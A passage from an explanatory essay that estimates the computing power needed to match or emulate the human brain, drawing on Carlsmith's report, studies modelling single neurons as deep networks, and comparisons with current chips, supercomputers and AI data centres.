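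This doesn't prove that 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain, because the brain doesn't do FLOP. In principle, a machine can compute without erasing anything. For example, it could multiply two numbers and keep one of them, so that the other could be recovered from the result. If the brain did much of its computing that way, the limit on erasures wouldn't limit its computing.

There is quite strong evidence that the brain does not save energy by avoiding the erasure of information. A computer that rarely erased information would still need parts that waste almost no energy, and the brain's parts waste a lot. Each molecule of ATP releases about 25 kT of energy, while Landauer's principle requires only 0.69 kT per erased bit. On Lennie's figures, a cortical spike therefore uses nearly a hundred billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit, and each synaptic event uses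 about five million times that minimum.

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised on Carlsmith's report, was very confident that the brain needs at least 10 molecules of ATP to do anything as useful as one FLOP. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules a second, which would limit it to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith notes that this reasoning hardly uses Landauer's principle. Most of the experts are persuaded by how hot, wet and noisy the brain is, and the exact value of the physical minimum matters little. The Landauer-based figure of 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s is therefore better treated as an informed guess at an upper bound than as a limit set by physics.

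### Measuring communication

Even a fast processor sits idle if it can't get data quickly enough. Carlsmith's last approach is therefore to measure how fast information moves around the brain and infer how much computing power would be useful.

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, used a benchmark for supercomputers called traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer generates a large network of points joined by lines and searches through it, and the score is the number of lines (edges) it follows each second. Nobody can run this test on a brain, but the brain is already a network, with neurons for points and synapses for lines. Grace counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one traversed edge:

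1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

Sequoia, the best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, scored 2.3 × 10^13, so the brain was between roughly one and thirty times as powerful.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts an estimate of the brain's traversed edges per second (TEPS) into FLOP/s, using eight supercomputers for which both scores were available. These machines reached about 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs the equivalent of 0.9 × 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

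The estimate based on traversed edges is less independent of the first approach than it looks, because a traversed edge is the same thing as a synaptic event. It assumes about 530 FLOP per synaptic event, the ratio of FLOP to traversed edges in eight supercomputers, whereas Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100. That ratio reflects how engineers happened to balance the two capacities in those machines, and AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain strikes a similar balance.

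Carlsmith also reports Christiano's comparison of the brain with the V100, a graphics processor. By Christiano's rough figures, the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. The V100 moves 10 times as much data over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If evolution optimized the brain about as well as engineers optimized the chip, the brain's computing power should also be no greater than the chip's, which is about 10^14 FLOP/s.

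The comparison changes a great deal when we include memory. The V100 holds 3 × 10^10 bytes. If each synapse stores about one byte, the brain holds 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and matching that would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 of the chips. Together they would do 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, whether or not the brain needs that much. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the speed of connections between chips, not processing power, as the main hardware obstacles to simulating a mammal's brain, so the FLOP/s figure may be the easiest requirement to meet.

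### Doing the job or copying the detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives much larger estimates than most of those above because they are for the computing power needed to emulate a human brain in real time, at several levels of detail. The table lists some of these figures, as Carlsmith and AI Impacts report them.

| Level of detail | What the copy has to track | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
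| Spiking network | each neuron's spikes and each synapse | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | voltages and ion flows along each cell's branches | 10^22 |
| Metabolism | concentrations of chemicals inside and around cells | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | the state of each complex | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | the random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

These figures were rough. Carlsmith points out that the entry for spiking networks doesn't follow the method used for the others, which would multiply 10^15 components by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second to give 10^19 FLOP/s. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants thought the necessary level lay between the spiking network and metabolism. The computing power needed for those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and people who attend such workshops are not a typical sample of neuroscientists.

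The published estimates that AI Impacts collected run from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Henry Markram, who led a large project to simulate the brain, gives a higher figure, about 4 × 10^29, for a real-time simulation of every molecule. These estimates differ too much to all measure the same thing. Moravec and Drexler estimated the computation needed to do the brain's job by any method that works, while Markram estimated what it would take to copy the brain's physical detail, whether or not the job depends on it.

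Carlsmith uses the V100, a chip that we understand completely, to show how far an estimate based on a machine's parts can exceed the computation the machine performs. The V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. An investigator who knew nothing about computers might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Similarly, programmers simulated an old microprocessor, the 6502, transistor by transistor. The original ran at about a million cycles a second, but the simulation ran at about a thousand on a computer that itself ran at about a billion.

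Carlsmith's count of synaptic events falls between the two kinds of estimate. It assumes that reproducing the brain's signals one by one would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. The count would be too high if many synaptic events go into each useful operation, as many transistor switches do in a chip, and too low if a synapse or neuron does much more computation than the simple models allow.

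Nobody has settled which biological details a faithful copy of a brain needs, even for a very small brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of the connections between them since 1986. In 2020, no simulation yet behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and Carlsmith judged that a lack of computing power was not the main reason. Zanichelli and colleagues report that newer models reproduce particular behaviours, but they still list the question of which details are needed as unresolved.

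### What rest changes

None of these estimates is for a low-attention state. Carlsmith's covers any cognitive task, including writing software and reviewing a scientific paper. But we can adapt the calculation to a brain that is resting or on autopilot, because only one of its three factors, the firing rate, would change much. The number of synapses stays the same, and each spike takes the same number of operations to handle whatever it is about.

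A hard task raises the brain's energy use by about 5% at most. If most of the brain's energy goes to signalling, the number of synaptic events probably falls by a similar proportion when the task ends, for example from 10^15 a second during mental arithmetic to about 0.95 × 10^15 during a daydream. If spikes use as little energy as Lennie estimates, rest might roughly halve their number. That is the largest reduction that is plausible given the energy figures, and it is tiny compared with the range of estimates for the brain's operations per second, 10^13 to 10^17. Copying the brain's activity at rest would therefore take nearly as much computation as copying its activity during a difficult task.

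The saving also depends on how the program deals with silence. Some simulations divide time into small steps, commonly a thousandth of a second, and update every synapse at every step whether or not a spike has arrived. With one FLOP per update, the cost is

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps per second = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the cost of doing one FLOP only when a spike arrives. It is also completely insensitive to what the brain is doing. Such a program would do exactly as much arithmetic for a brain under deep anaesthesia as for one in the middle of an exam.

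A program that computes only when spikes arrive can do less work when neurons are quiet. If a synapse's state fades after each spike, the program can leave it alone until the next spike, then calculate in one step how far it has faded. But it can't skip all the work. In 2009 Rajagopal Ananthanarayanan and colleagues at IBM simulated a large cortical network by updating each neuron at every time step and each synapse only when a spike reached it. In a program like that, the computation needed to update the neurons doesn't fall at rest.

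As an illustration, if a brain has 3 × 10^14 synapses, each synapse receives one spike a second, and each spike takes 10 FLOP, the synapses need 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. A fairly simple model of a neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, so 10^11 neurons need another 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, which brings the total to 4.3 × 10^15. If rest reduced the number of spikes by 5%, the total would fall by about 3.5%, and if it halved them, by about 35%.

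Some parts of the brain may be difficult to simulate by updating them only when spikes arrive. Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly from one cell into another, carry small voltage changes all the time, even between spikes. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, told Carlsmith that a model can treat them as connections that update at every time step. They would then have to be about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid taking up most of the computation. If synapses learn through several variables that keep affecting one another between spikes, they might need constant updating too.

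Artificial neural networks have a version of the same problem. Many of the numbers inside them are zero, and ordinary chips multiply by the zeros anyway. Cerebras, a company that makes chips designed to avoid this, estimates that 50 to 98% of the multiplications are wasted. It has an interest in a high figure, but the waste itself isn't in dispute. Carlsmith regards the waste as an engineering problem that is little evidence of what the brain's tasks require.

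A machine that only has to produce routine behaviour needs less computation than one that reproduces the brain's activity. It doesn't have to process every spike at every synapse, and it can omit most of the computation budgeted for learning, since familiar tasks such as tying shoes require little new learning. A 2020 program that identifies and locates objects in photographs used about 3 × 10^11 FLOP per image. Running it ten times a second would take 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, about 1/300 of Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain. Finding objects is only part of driving, so this comparison gives just a rough sense of scale.

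Christiano expected that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to the most efficient possible. No program could do such tasks with much less computation than the brain uses. Washing dishes and driving home are probably not among them, since a person can do either while planning a meal.

Leaving out the cerebellum would probably reduce the computation needed for routine activity only slightly. It contains most of the brain's neurons, but it makes up about a tenth of the brain's mass and uses less than a tenth of its energy. There are reports of people born without one whose intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all, but their movements can suffer, and routines such as driving and washing dishes depend on practised movement.

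Running a program also takes much less computation than creating it. The image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much. Years of practice on the road helped shape a driver's brain, and none of the FLOP/s estimates include that practice.

The machine's designers also have to plan for its periods of heaviest computation. A program might do very little arithmetic for nineteen minutes of a twenty-minute drive, but its computer would still have to be fast enough for the one minute when driving requires close attention.

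## How much computation one neuron does

Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s includes only a modest amount of arithmetic for determining when each neuron fires. Some neuroscientists argue that a single cortical neuron computes as much as an artificial neural network several layers deep. Running such a network for each of the brain's 86 billion neurons would take around 10^21 FLOP/s, ten thousand times the top of the range.

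### What a weighted sum leaves out

An artificial unit's output depends only on the weighted sum of its inputs. A point neuron, the simplified cell in many brain simulations, also adds up weighted inputs, but their timing matters because its voltage leaks away between inputs and resets after each spike. In both models, where an input arrives on the cell has no effect.

In a real neuron, a synapse's location matters a good deal. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have branching dendrites that carry thousands of synapses. The branches contain voltage-dependent channels. If enough neighbouring synapses are active at about the same time, these channels can produce a local spike in one branch, even if the cell body never fires.

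Much of this depends on the NMDA receptor, a protein at excitatory synapses. Magnesium ions block its channel until the voltage around it rises. An incoming signal therefore lets far more current through if nearby synapses have already excited the same branch. The channel also stays open for tens of milliseconds, so signals can reinforce one another without arriving at exactly the same moment.

The order of the inputs matters too. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, simulated one branch of a mouse neuron with nine synapses along it and activated them 5 milliseconds apart in different orders. The peak voltage at the cell body was higher when the activity ran from the tip of the branch towards the cell body than in the reverse order. A plain weighted sum of the nine inputs would be the same in any order.

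There are also simple problems that a single weighted sum can't solve. One is "exclusive or", which requires a unit to fire when exactly one of its two inputs is active. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂, and the unit fires when the sum exceeds a threshold θ. It has to stay silent when there is no input, so θ can't be negative. It has to fire for either input alone, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ. But then

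w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ

and the unit also fires when both inputs are active, which is wrong. Artificial networks solve the problem with an extra layer. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes evidence that a single compartment of a human dendrite can solve it alone.

### Copying a rat neuron with a deep network

Beniaguev, Segev and London measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to copy it. They began with a point neuron with 100 synapses. A single artificial unit predicted its spikes almost perfectly from the previous 80 milliseconds of input.

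They then turned to a detailed model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the touch area of a rat's cortex. The model had the shape of a real cell and a dozen kinds of ion channel along its branches. They fed it random spikes, at most the equivalent of 8,000 excitatory synapses receiving one spike a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses receiving four. The model cell fired about once a second. The artificial networks had to predict, from the input spikes alone, the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell would fire in each millisecond.

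Ordinary networks of many shapes and sizes failed. The team succeeded with a temporally convolutional network, in which each layer applies the same weights at every millisecond to a window of recent activity in the layer below. It had seven layers of 128 units and explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage. The version published in *Neuron*, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the required depth as five to eight layers and reports that the network also performs well on inputs very unlike those it was trained on.

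The seven-layer network predicted spikes with an AUC of 0.9911. The AUC is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond in which the cell fired higher than a random one in which it didn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is less impressive than it looks because the cell is silent in 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds. At the threshold the team chose, the network wrongly flagged 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, which is about two false alarms a second, while the cell fired only about once a second. Some of the false alarms were probably near misses, since a spike predicted a millisecond late counts as one.

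The team then removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, leaving its other receptors and channels in place, and increased the input so that it still fired about once a second. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units now predicted its spikes just as well, with a score of 0.9913. Most of the depth needed earlier was therefore due to the NMDA receptors. Even without them, the cell was too complex for the single unit that had copied the point neuron.

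This was an experiment on a model of a cell. Carlsmith points out that nobody can reliably measure how a living neuron turns a full pattern of inputs across its branches into spikes, so we don't know how accurate the detailed models are.

### Are human neurons more complex?

A study by the same group and a Dutch collaborator, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, compared human neurons with those of rats. An earlier version, *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* by Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues, describes detailed models of 24 pyramidal cells, 12 human and 12 rat, from layers 2 to 6 of the cortex. The team trained the same three-layer network to copy each cell and measured its error. They gave each modeled cell 12,000 ten-second stretches of simulated input, adjusted so that every cell fired about once a second.

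Their measure, the functional complexity index (FCI), rises as the network's AUC falls:

FCI = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) / 2

An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. The human cells averaged 0.380 and the rat cells 0.224. The team's data release, Hugging Face's *FCI neuron TCNs*, lists every cell's score, and the lowest human score (0.315) is above the highest rat score (0.251). The averages correspond to AUCs of about 0.994 for the human cells and 0.997 for the rat cells, so the network's error was roughly twice as large for a human cell.

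*Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of human cells in the upper cortex total 11.6 millimetres on average, against 5.5 for rodent cells. In Aizenbud and colleagues' data, dendrite surface area alone accounted for 74% of the variation in the index. Synapses mattered at least as much. When the team gave every cell rat-type synapses, the gap between the species shrank considerably, although the human cells still scored higher. The human-type synapses let in more current, and their NMDA receptors responded more steeply to voltage. Either change alone raised the scores only slightly, but both together raised them a lot. The case for more complex human neurons therefore depends on measurements of how steeply human NMDA receptors respond, and at least one study has reported a different steepness.

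The university's press release, AlphaGalileo's *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, claims an advantage over "other mammals", but the only other mammal in the study was the rat. The models omitted the voltage-dependent channels in the branches because there are too few measurements to set them accurately. This probably helps explain why three-layer networks copied every one of these human cells more accurately than a seven-layer network had copied the earlier rat cell, which had all its channels. The tests differed in other ways, so the index is better for ranking cells within one study than for measuring how much computation a cell does.

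### Multiplying by 86 billion

The networks in Hugging Face's release take up 59 megabytes each. At 4 bytes per weight, that is about 15 million weights. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, and the network has to run once for every millisecond of brain activity:

15 × 10^6 weights × 2 FLOP × 1,000 per second = 3 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron

3 × 10^10 × 8.6 × 10^10 neurons ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP/s

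Carlsmith estimates that deep networks of this kind, including some that model retinal cells, need 10^7 to 10^10 FLOP/s per cell. The table compares them with simpler models.

| Model of each neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Simple point neuron | 5,000 to 13,000 | 4 × 10^14 to 10^15 |
| Point neuron with several types of ion channel (Hodgkin-Huxley) | about 10^6 | 10^17 |
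| Deep network, Carlsmith's highest figure | 10^10 | 10^21 |
| Three-layer network of the 2026 study | 3 × 10^10 | 2.6 × 10^21 |

The point-neuron figures leave out the work of processing synaptic events, while the deep networks include it, because they take in the raw spikes.

Multiplying by every neuron in the brain gives too high a figure, because most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with only a few short branches, and they are presumably much easier to copy. Counting only the cortex's 16 billion neurons gives 1.6 × 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is still more than a thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range.

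The brain almost certainly doesn't perform 10^21 operations per second. Its 20 watts would leave 2 × 10^-20 joules for each, about a fifth of the energy in one molecule of ATP and far below Christiano's minimum of ten molecules. Imitating a neuron can still take 10^10 FLOP/s, just as simulating a falling leaf's path takes a lot of computation although the leaf does no arithmetic.

### A cheaper program for the same job

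Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound. Training produces a network that works but may be much larger than necessary, and they tried only two types of network. Their network was already several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it copied.

Some reductions in computation need no new discovery. Nearly all of the 15 million weights in the 2026 networks are in the first layer, which receives the incoming spikes, because each later layer connects only 128 units to 128 others. In any millisecond, almost all of the first layer's inputs are zero. A program that skipped the zeros would need perhaps a tenth of the arithmetic and make identical predictions.

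A much simpler model may also be good enough. Carlsmith cites a 2018 study of a detailed model cell under realistic input. The researchers added up the inputs across the cell's whole tree of branches, passed the total through a single curved function, and predicted the cell's voltage with over 90% accuracy. They didn't try to predict spikes, which is harder. A model of intermediate complexity could treat each branch as a separate unit. Assuming 100 branches per cell and 10 FLOP per branch per millisecond, it would need 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain even if every neuron were that elaborate.

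A machine also probably doesn't have to match the brain's spike timing to the millisecond. A spike that reaches a synapse may release no chemical, and the chance of release ranges from under 10% to over 90% between synapses, so the same input can produce different output. In one large simulation, changing a single spike out of millions reorganised the network's firing within half a second. Real brains constantly tolerate such disturbances, so what they do probably doesn't depend on the exact timing of most spikes. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts, though not all. Hearing, for example, clearly relies on precise timing.

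A simple neuron model might be accurate on average and still miss something important. Carlsmith compares this to predicting many features of human conversation, such as common sounds, changes in volume and turn-taking, without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

*What can a neuron compute* (2026) provides the best evidence that dendrites can do useful work. It used a trained copy of a rat pyramidal cell to find synaptic strengths and positions that would make the detailed model perform a task. That single model cell learned to classify images and sounds, and to determine whether a string of ten binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. Collapsing the branches markedly reduced its performance. But a computer can solve the ten-digit problem with nine "exclusive or" operations, so a task that defeats a single artificial unit doesn't necessarily require much computation. The optimisation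 method was also an engineering tool, so the result doesn't establish that real neurons ever arrive at such settings.

Dendrites are a good reason to doubt the bottom of Carlsmith's range, where a neuron does little more than add, but a much weaker reason to go as high as 10^21 if the aim is to match the brain's abilities. An emulation that has to reproduce each cell's spikes would need to model dendrites in more detail, though not necessarily with this particular network.

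### Dendrites in living animals

Most of this evidence comes from simulations or from tissue in a dish. Balind, Lükő and colleagues (2026) note in *Distinct types of dendritic Ca2+ spikes in CA3 pyramidal neurons* that researchers had found many kinds of dendritic spike in such tissue, but still did not know how common they are in a living brain or what they do there.

An experiment published in *Science* in July 2026 gives a partial answer for routine activity. Attila Losonczy's team imaged the voltage in the branches of neurons in the hippocampus while mice explored virtual spaces for water. In familiar spaces, activity in the branches generally matched activity in the cell body, according to UT Southwestern's *Dendrites may be key to learning and memory, study suggests* (2026). But after the researchers moved the reward, some branches kept the old pattern while the cell body adjusted.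 In an entirely new space, some branches changed before the cell body did.

If the human cortex works the same way, a model without dendritic branches would lose the least accuracy when someone drives a familiar road and the most when the road is closed and the driver has to find another way home. That is a long way to extrapolate from the mouse hippocampus, and there is some doubt about the mouse finding too. Gabrielle Girardeau, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved in the work, told Mesa (2026, *Dendrites compute independently of cell body*) that neurons in this region are so densely interconnected that some of the dendrites' apparent independence could come from the surrounding network.

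Dendritic branches that had been active together while the mice explored stayed coordinated while they rested, and replayed the same patterns. The branches may therefore help consolidate memories, as replay in cell bodies seems to.

A neuron's branches may also be more or less independent depending on how active the rest of the brain is. *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* notes that the number of separate local spikes a cell can sustain varies with the background input it receives. Average cortical firing seems to change little between effort and rest, so this number probably doesn't change much either, but nobody has measured it in a resting person.

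### Modulators, glia and changing synapses

The networks that copy single cells leave out everything that reaches a neuron by other routes. Neuromodulators such as noradrenaline, dopamine, serotonin and acetylcholine spread through whole regions and change how strongly neurons respond, often for seconds or longer. Simulating them needn't add much arithmetic. Multiplying every neuron's response by one modulator level, updated ten times a second, would take about 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Carlsmith's best guess for the whole brain. It is harder to work out what each modulator does to each type of cell.

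Of the things these models omit, neuromodulation is the most likely to differ between rest and activity. Cells that release noradrenaline fire less as an animal gets drowsy, and the connections of the brain's arousal centres, which include several sources of modulators, also change. A model with fixed modulator levels might reproduce an alert driver's brain activity fairly well, but it couldn't reproduce the changes as the driver drifts towards sleep.

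Astrocytes, a type of glial cell, clear signalling chemicals from around synapses, help supply neurons with fuel, and have their own calcium signals that last for seconds. Because these signals are slow, a program could update them rarely. Even at 1,000 FLOP per update and ten updates a second, 85 billion glia would need only about 10^15 FLOP/s, similar to what the simple point neurons in the table need. The 1,000 is a guess, and an astrocyte that treated each of its many synapses separately would need far more. It isn't clear whether glia matter more or less at rest.

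Lasting changes in synapses are harder to add, because a network trained to copy a neuron copies it with its synapses frozen. Beniaguev and colleagues propose that learning would change only the weights in the network's first layer, since the deeper layers represent the cell's fixed properties. But the rule for changing those weights may depend on the neuron's branches. In unpublished simulations of rat cortex that Mesa describes, synapses near the cell body needed dozens of precisely timed pairings with the cell's own spikes to strengthen, while synapses far from it strengthened without any spike if enough of them were active at once. A point neuron couldn't follow this rule, because it doesn't represent how far each synapse is from the cell body.

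A machine that only has to drive a familiar road could probably keep its synapses fixed. Quiet rest may be different, because if replay strengthens memories, a resting brain is still changing its connections, and a copy with fixed synapses would gradually diverge from it.

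## What today's computers can supply

Carlsmith's best guess is that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the human brain does. One AI chip now in production is faster than that, and the largest AI data centre is faster than 10^21 FLOP/s, which Carlsmith thinks is more than 90% likely to be enough. Copying a brain at full speed is still hard, because a computer has to store the state of every synapse and carry spikes between chips.

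### Three machines and their speeds

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific programs traditionally use 64 bits, which gives about 16 decimal digits. AI programs work well with far fewer bits, and AI chips run much faster that way. NVIDIA lists speeds for Rubin, its leading chip of 2026, that range from 3.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 64 bits to 5 × 10^16 at 4 bits. The 4-bit figure assumes that the chip can skip many zeros in the data. Without that assumption, the speed at 8 bits is 1.75 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This is the fairest figure to compare with a count of synaptic events, since Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are enough to add one synapse's contribution.

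The 8-bit speed still overstates how fast the chip could run a neuron model. The chip reaches that speed when multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a language model. NVIDIA's figure for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is 1.3 × 10^14 operations per second, over a hundred times lower. A neuron model would need some of this slower arithmetic, because an 8-bit number has only 256 possible values and would round away the tiny changes in voltage at each step.

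El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is an exascale supercomputer, meaning that it exceeds 10^18 FLOP/s using 64-bit numbers. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard test, in which a computer solves a very large set of equations. It reaches 1.67 × 10^19 FLOP/s when it may use shorter numbers for part of the work. The Chinese machine LineShine overtook El Capitan in June with 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the ten fastest systems were the same in November as in June, according to TOP500 (2026). El Capitan is the more useful example here because its memory and approximate cost are known.

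SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, permits and company documents, puts its computing power at 1.475 million times that of an H100, an older NVIDIA chip. In August, when the site had the power of 1.112 million H100s, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that it could do 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations per second and had cost $35.8 billion. At the same speed and cost per H100-equivalent, the site now does about 2.9 × 10^21 operations per second and has cost about $47 billion.

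| | Rubin chip | El Capitan | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 1.75 × 10^16 (8-bit) | 1.8 × 10^18 (64-bit) | 2.9 × 10^21 (8-bit) |
| Fast memory | 288 gigabytes | 5.4 petabytes | probably over 100 petabytes |
| Power | 2.3 kilowatts | 30 megawatts | 1,246 megawatts |
| Approximate cost | $55,000 | $600 million | $47 billion |

Some of these figures are rough. The figure for the chip's power comes from the Tom's Hardware report *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*, and its price is a Morgan Stanley estimate in Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as typical for a supercomputer of this class. The memory of Colossus 2 is inferred from the roughly 440,000 chips it held in August, at about 190 to 290 gigabytes each. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*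 (2026), its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

The next table compares the three speeds with the main estimates for the brain.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Rubin chip, 8-bit | El Capitan, 64-bit | Colossus 2, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Carlsmith's main range | 10^13 | exceeds | exceeds | exceeds |
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | exceeds | exceeds | exceeds |
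| Carlsmith's best guess | 10^15 | exceeds | exceeds | exceeds |
| Top of Carlsmith's main range | 10^17 | about a sixth | exceeds | exceeds |
| Emulation of every spike, Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 | no | exceeds | exceeds |
| Carlsmith's cautious upper figure | 10^21 | no | no | exceeds |
| A deep network for every neuron | 2.6 × 10^21 | no | no | roughly equal |
| Emulation of voltages along each cell's branches | 10^22 | no | no | about a third |

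The chip's column depends heavily on the precision of the arithmetic. At 16 bits, the chip does 4 × 10^15 operations per second and still exceeds Carlsmith's best guess. At 32 bits it only just exceeds Moravec's estimate, and at 64 bits it exceeds only the first row. The last column is also generous, because Colossus 2 is a group of buildings that SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and the software company Cursor, and it may not be possible to run one program across the whole site.

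### Where the synapses go

A simulation has to keep something in memory for every synapse. At 4 bytes each, the low estimate of the number of synapses gives

10^14 synapses × 4 bytes = 4 × 10^14 bytes = 400 terabytes

and the high estimate, 10^15, gives 4 petabytes. Four bytes is not a lot. A synapse's strength fits in one. But the program also has to know which neuron the synapse belongs to, and naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, or nearly 5 bytes. Programmers can shorten these labels by numbering the neurons separately on each chip. Synapses that tire with use, or that learn, need further numbers.

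Storing 400 terabytes would fill the memory of about 1,400 Rubin chips. Together they do 2.4 × 10^19 8-bit FLOP/s, or 24,000 times Carlsmith's best guess, so nearly all of them would be needed only for their memory. NVIDIA sells the chips in racks of 72, and PC Gamer's *A single Nvidia Vera Rubin rack is estimated to cost $7,803,148* reports that memory accounts for $2 million of that price. At that price, twenty racks would cost about $156 million. Each rack also has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory attached to its ordinary processors. Six racks could hold all the synapses between the two kinds of memory, but the chips can read the slower kind only about a twentieth as fast.

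Rest doesn't reduce the number of synapses, so a daydreaming brain needs the same 400 terabytes.

The chips would also be limited by how fast they can read memory. A Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes a second from its own memory and do 1.75 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second, or about 900 operations for each byte it reads. Carlsmith allows between 1 and 100 FLOP per synaptic event, and each event needs several bytes, so the chip would spend most of its time waiting for data.

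The wait for memory is worst for programs that update every synapse at every time step. Reading all 288 gigabytes once takes 15 milliseconds. With one-millisecond steps, running in real time would require a thousand full reads a second, and the chip can manage about 67. One second of brain activity would take at least 15 seconds to compute, a real-time factor of 15. Zanichelli and colleagues give a tenth of a millisecond as the usual step, which would raise the factor to 150. At one FLOP per update, the chip would be using less than 0.03% of its 8-bit speed.

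Spreading the synapses over 15 times as many chips would restore real-time speed with the longer step. That is about 21,000 chips, far fewer than Colossus 2 has. A program can also avoid the problem by reading a synapse only when a spike arrives, which at one spike per second means one read per second instead of a thousand. But those reads are scattered across memory, and chips fetch scattered items more slowly than long continuous runs.

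General-purpose supercomputers have the same weakness. TOP500 also publishes results for a test that moves a lot of data for each calculation, as many scientific programs do. LineShine leads that list too, with 2.2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, 1% of its speed on the standard test.

Memory and communication have long improved more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about 3-fold every two years, the speed of reading memory 1.6-fold, and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, these rates compound to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory size has also lagged. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory. If these trends continue to the end of 2031, chips will compute about 16 times faster than now but read memory only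 about 3 times faster and communicate only about 2 times faster.

### Moving spikes between chips

Once a simulated brain is spread over hundreds of chips, a neuron on one chip will have synapses on many others, and each of those chips has to learn when the neuron fires. The amount of traffic depends on the wiring. In the worst case, the wiring is so scattered that every chip needs to hear about every spike. If neurons fire once a second on average and a message needs 5 bytes to name the neuron, each chip has to take in

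8.6 × 10^10 spikes per second × 5 bytes = 4.3 × 10^11 bytes per second

or 430 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA lists 450 gigabytes a second of networking for each Rubin chip beyond its own rack, counting both directions, so about 225 can come in. The links would be too slow by a factor of two, even though the arithmetic would use a tiny part of the chips' capacity.

Real brains are easier, because most connections are short and a good layout would keep most spikes within a chip or a rack, where links are several times faster. Timing is harder to improve. A spike can reach a nearby neuron in about a millisecond, so the chips have to exchange spikes around a thousand times for every second of brain activity, and each round lasts until the slowest message arrives. Adding chips leaves each one with less arithmetic but more chips to wait for. A 2020 analysis that Zanichelli and colleagues cite found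 that memory speed and the delay on links between chips were key limits for every kind of neuron simulation it examined, from point neurons to cells with detailed branches.

Rest would at most halve spike traffic, and the links, like the processors, would still have to be fast enough for the busiest moments.

Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the hardware needed for a more detailed model, in which each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and synapses weaken or strengthen with recent use. They estimated that a single modern chip could simulate the brain of a worm or a fruit fly, and that a fairly small cluster could simulate a mouse brain. A human brain would need a cluster close in capability to the first Colossus, which had 100,000 H100s when they wrote. Colossus 2 is now about 15 times larger. These estimates leave out long-term learning, neuromodulators and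 glia, and assume that the links between chips are fast enough.

### Twenty watts against megawatts

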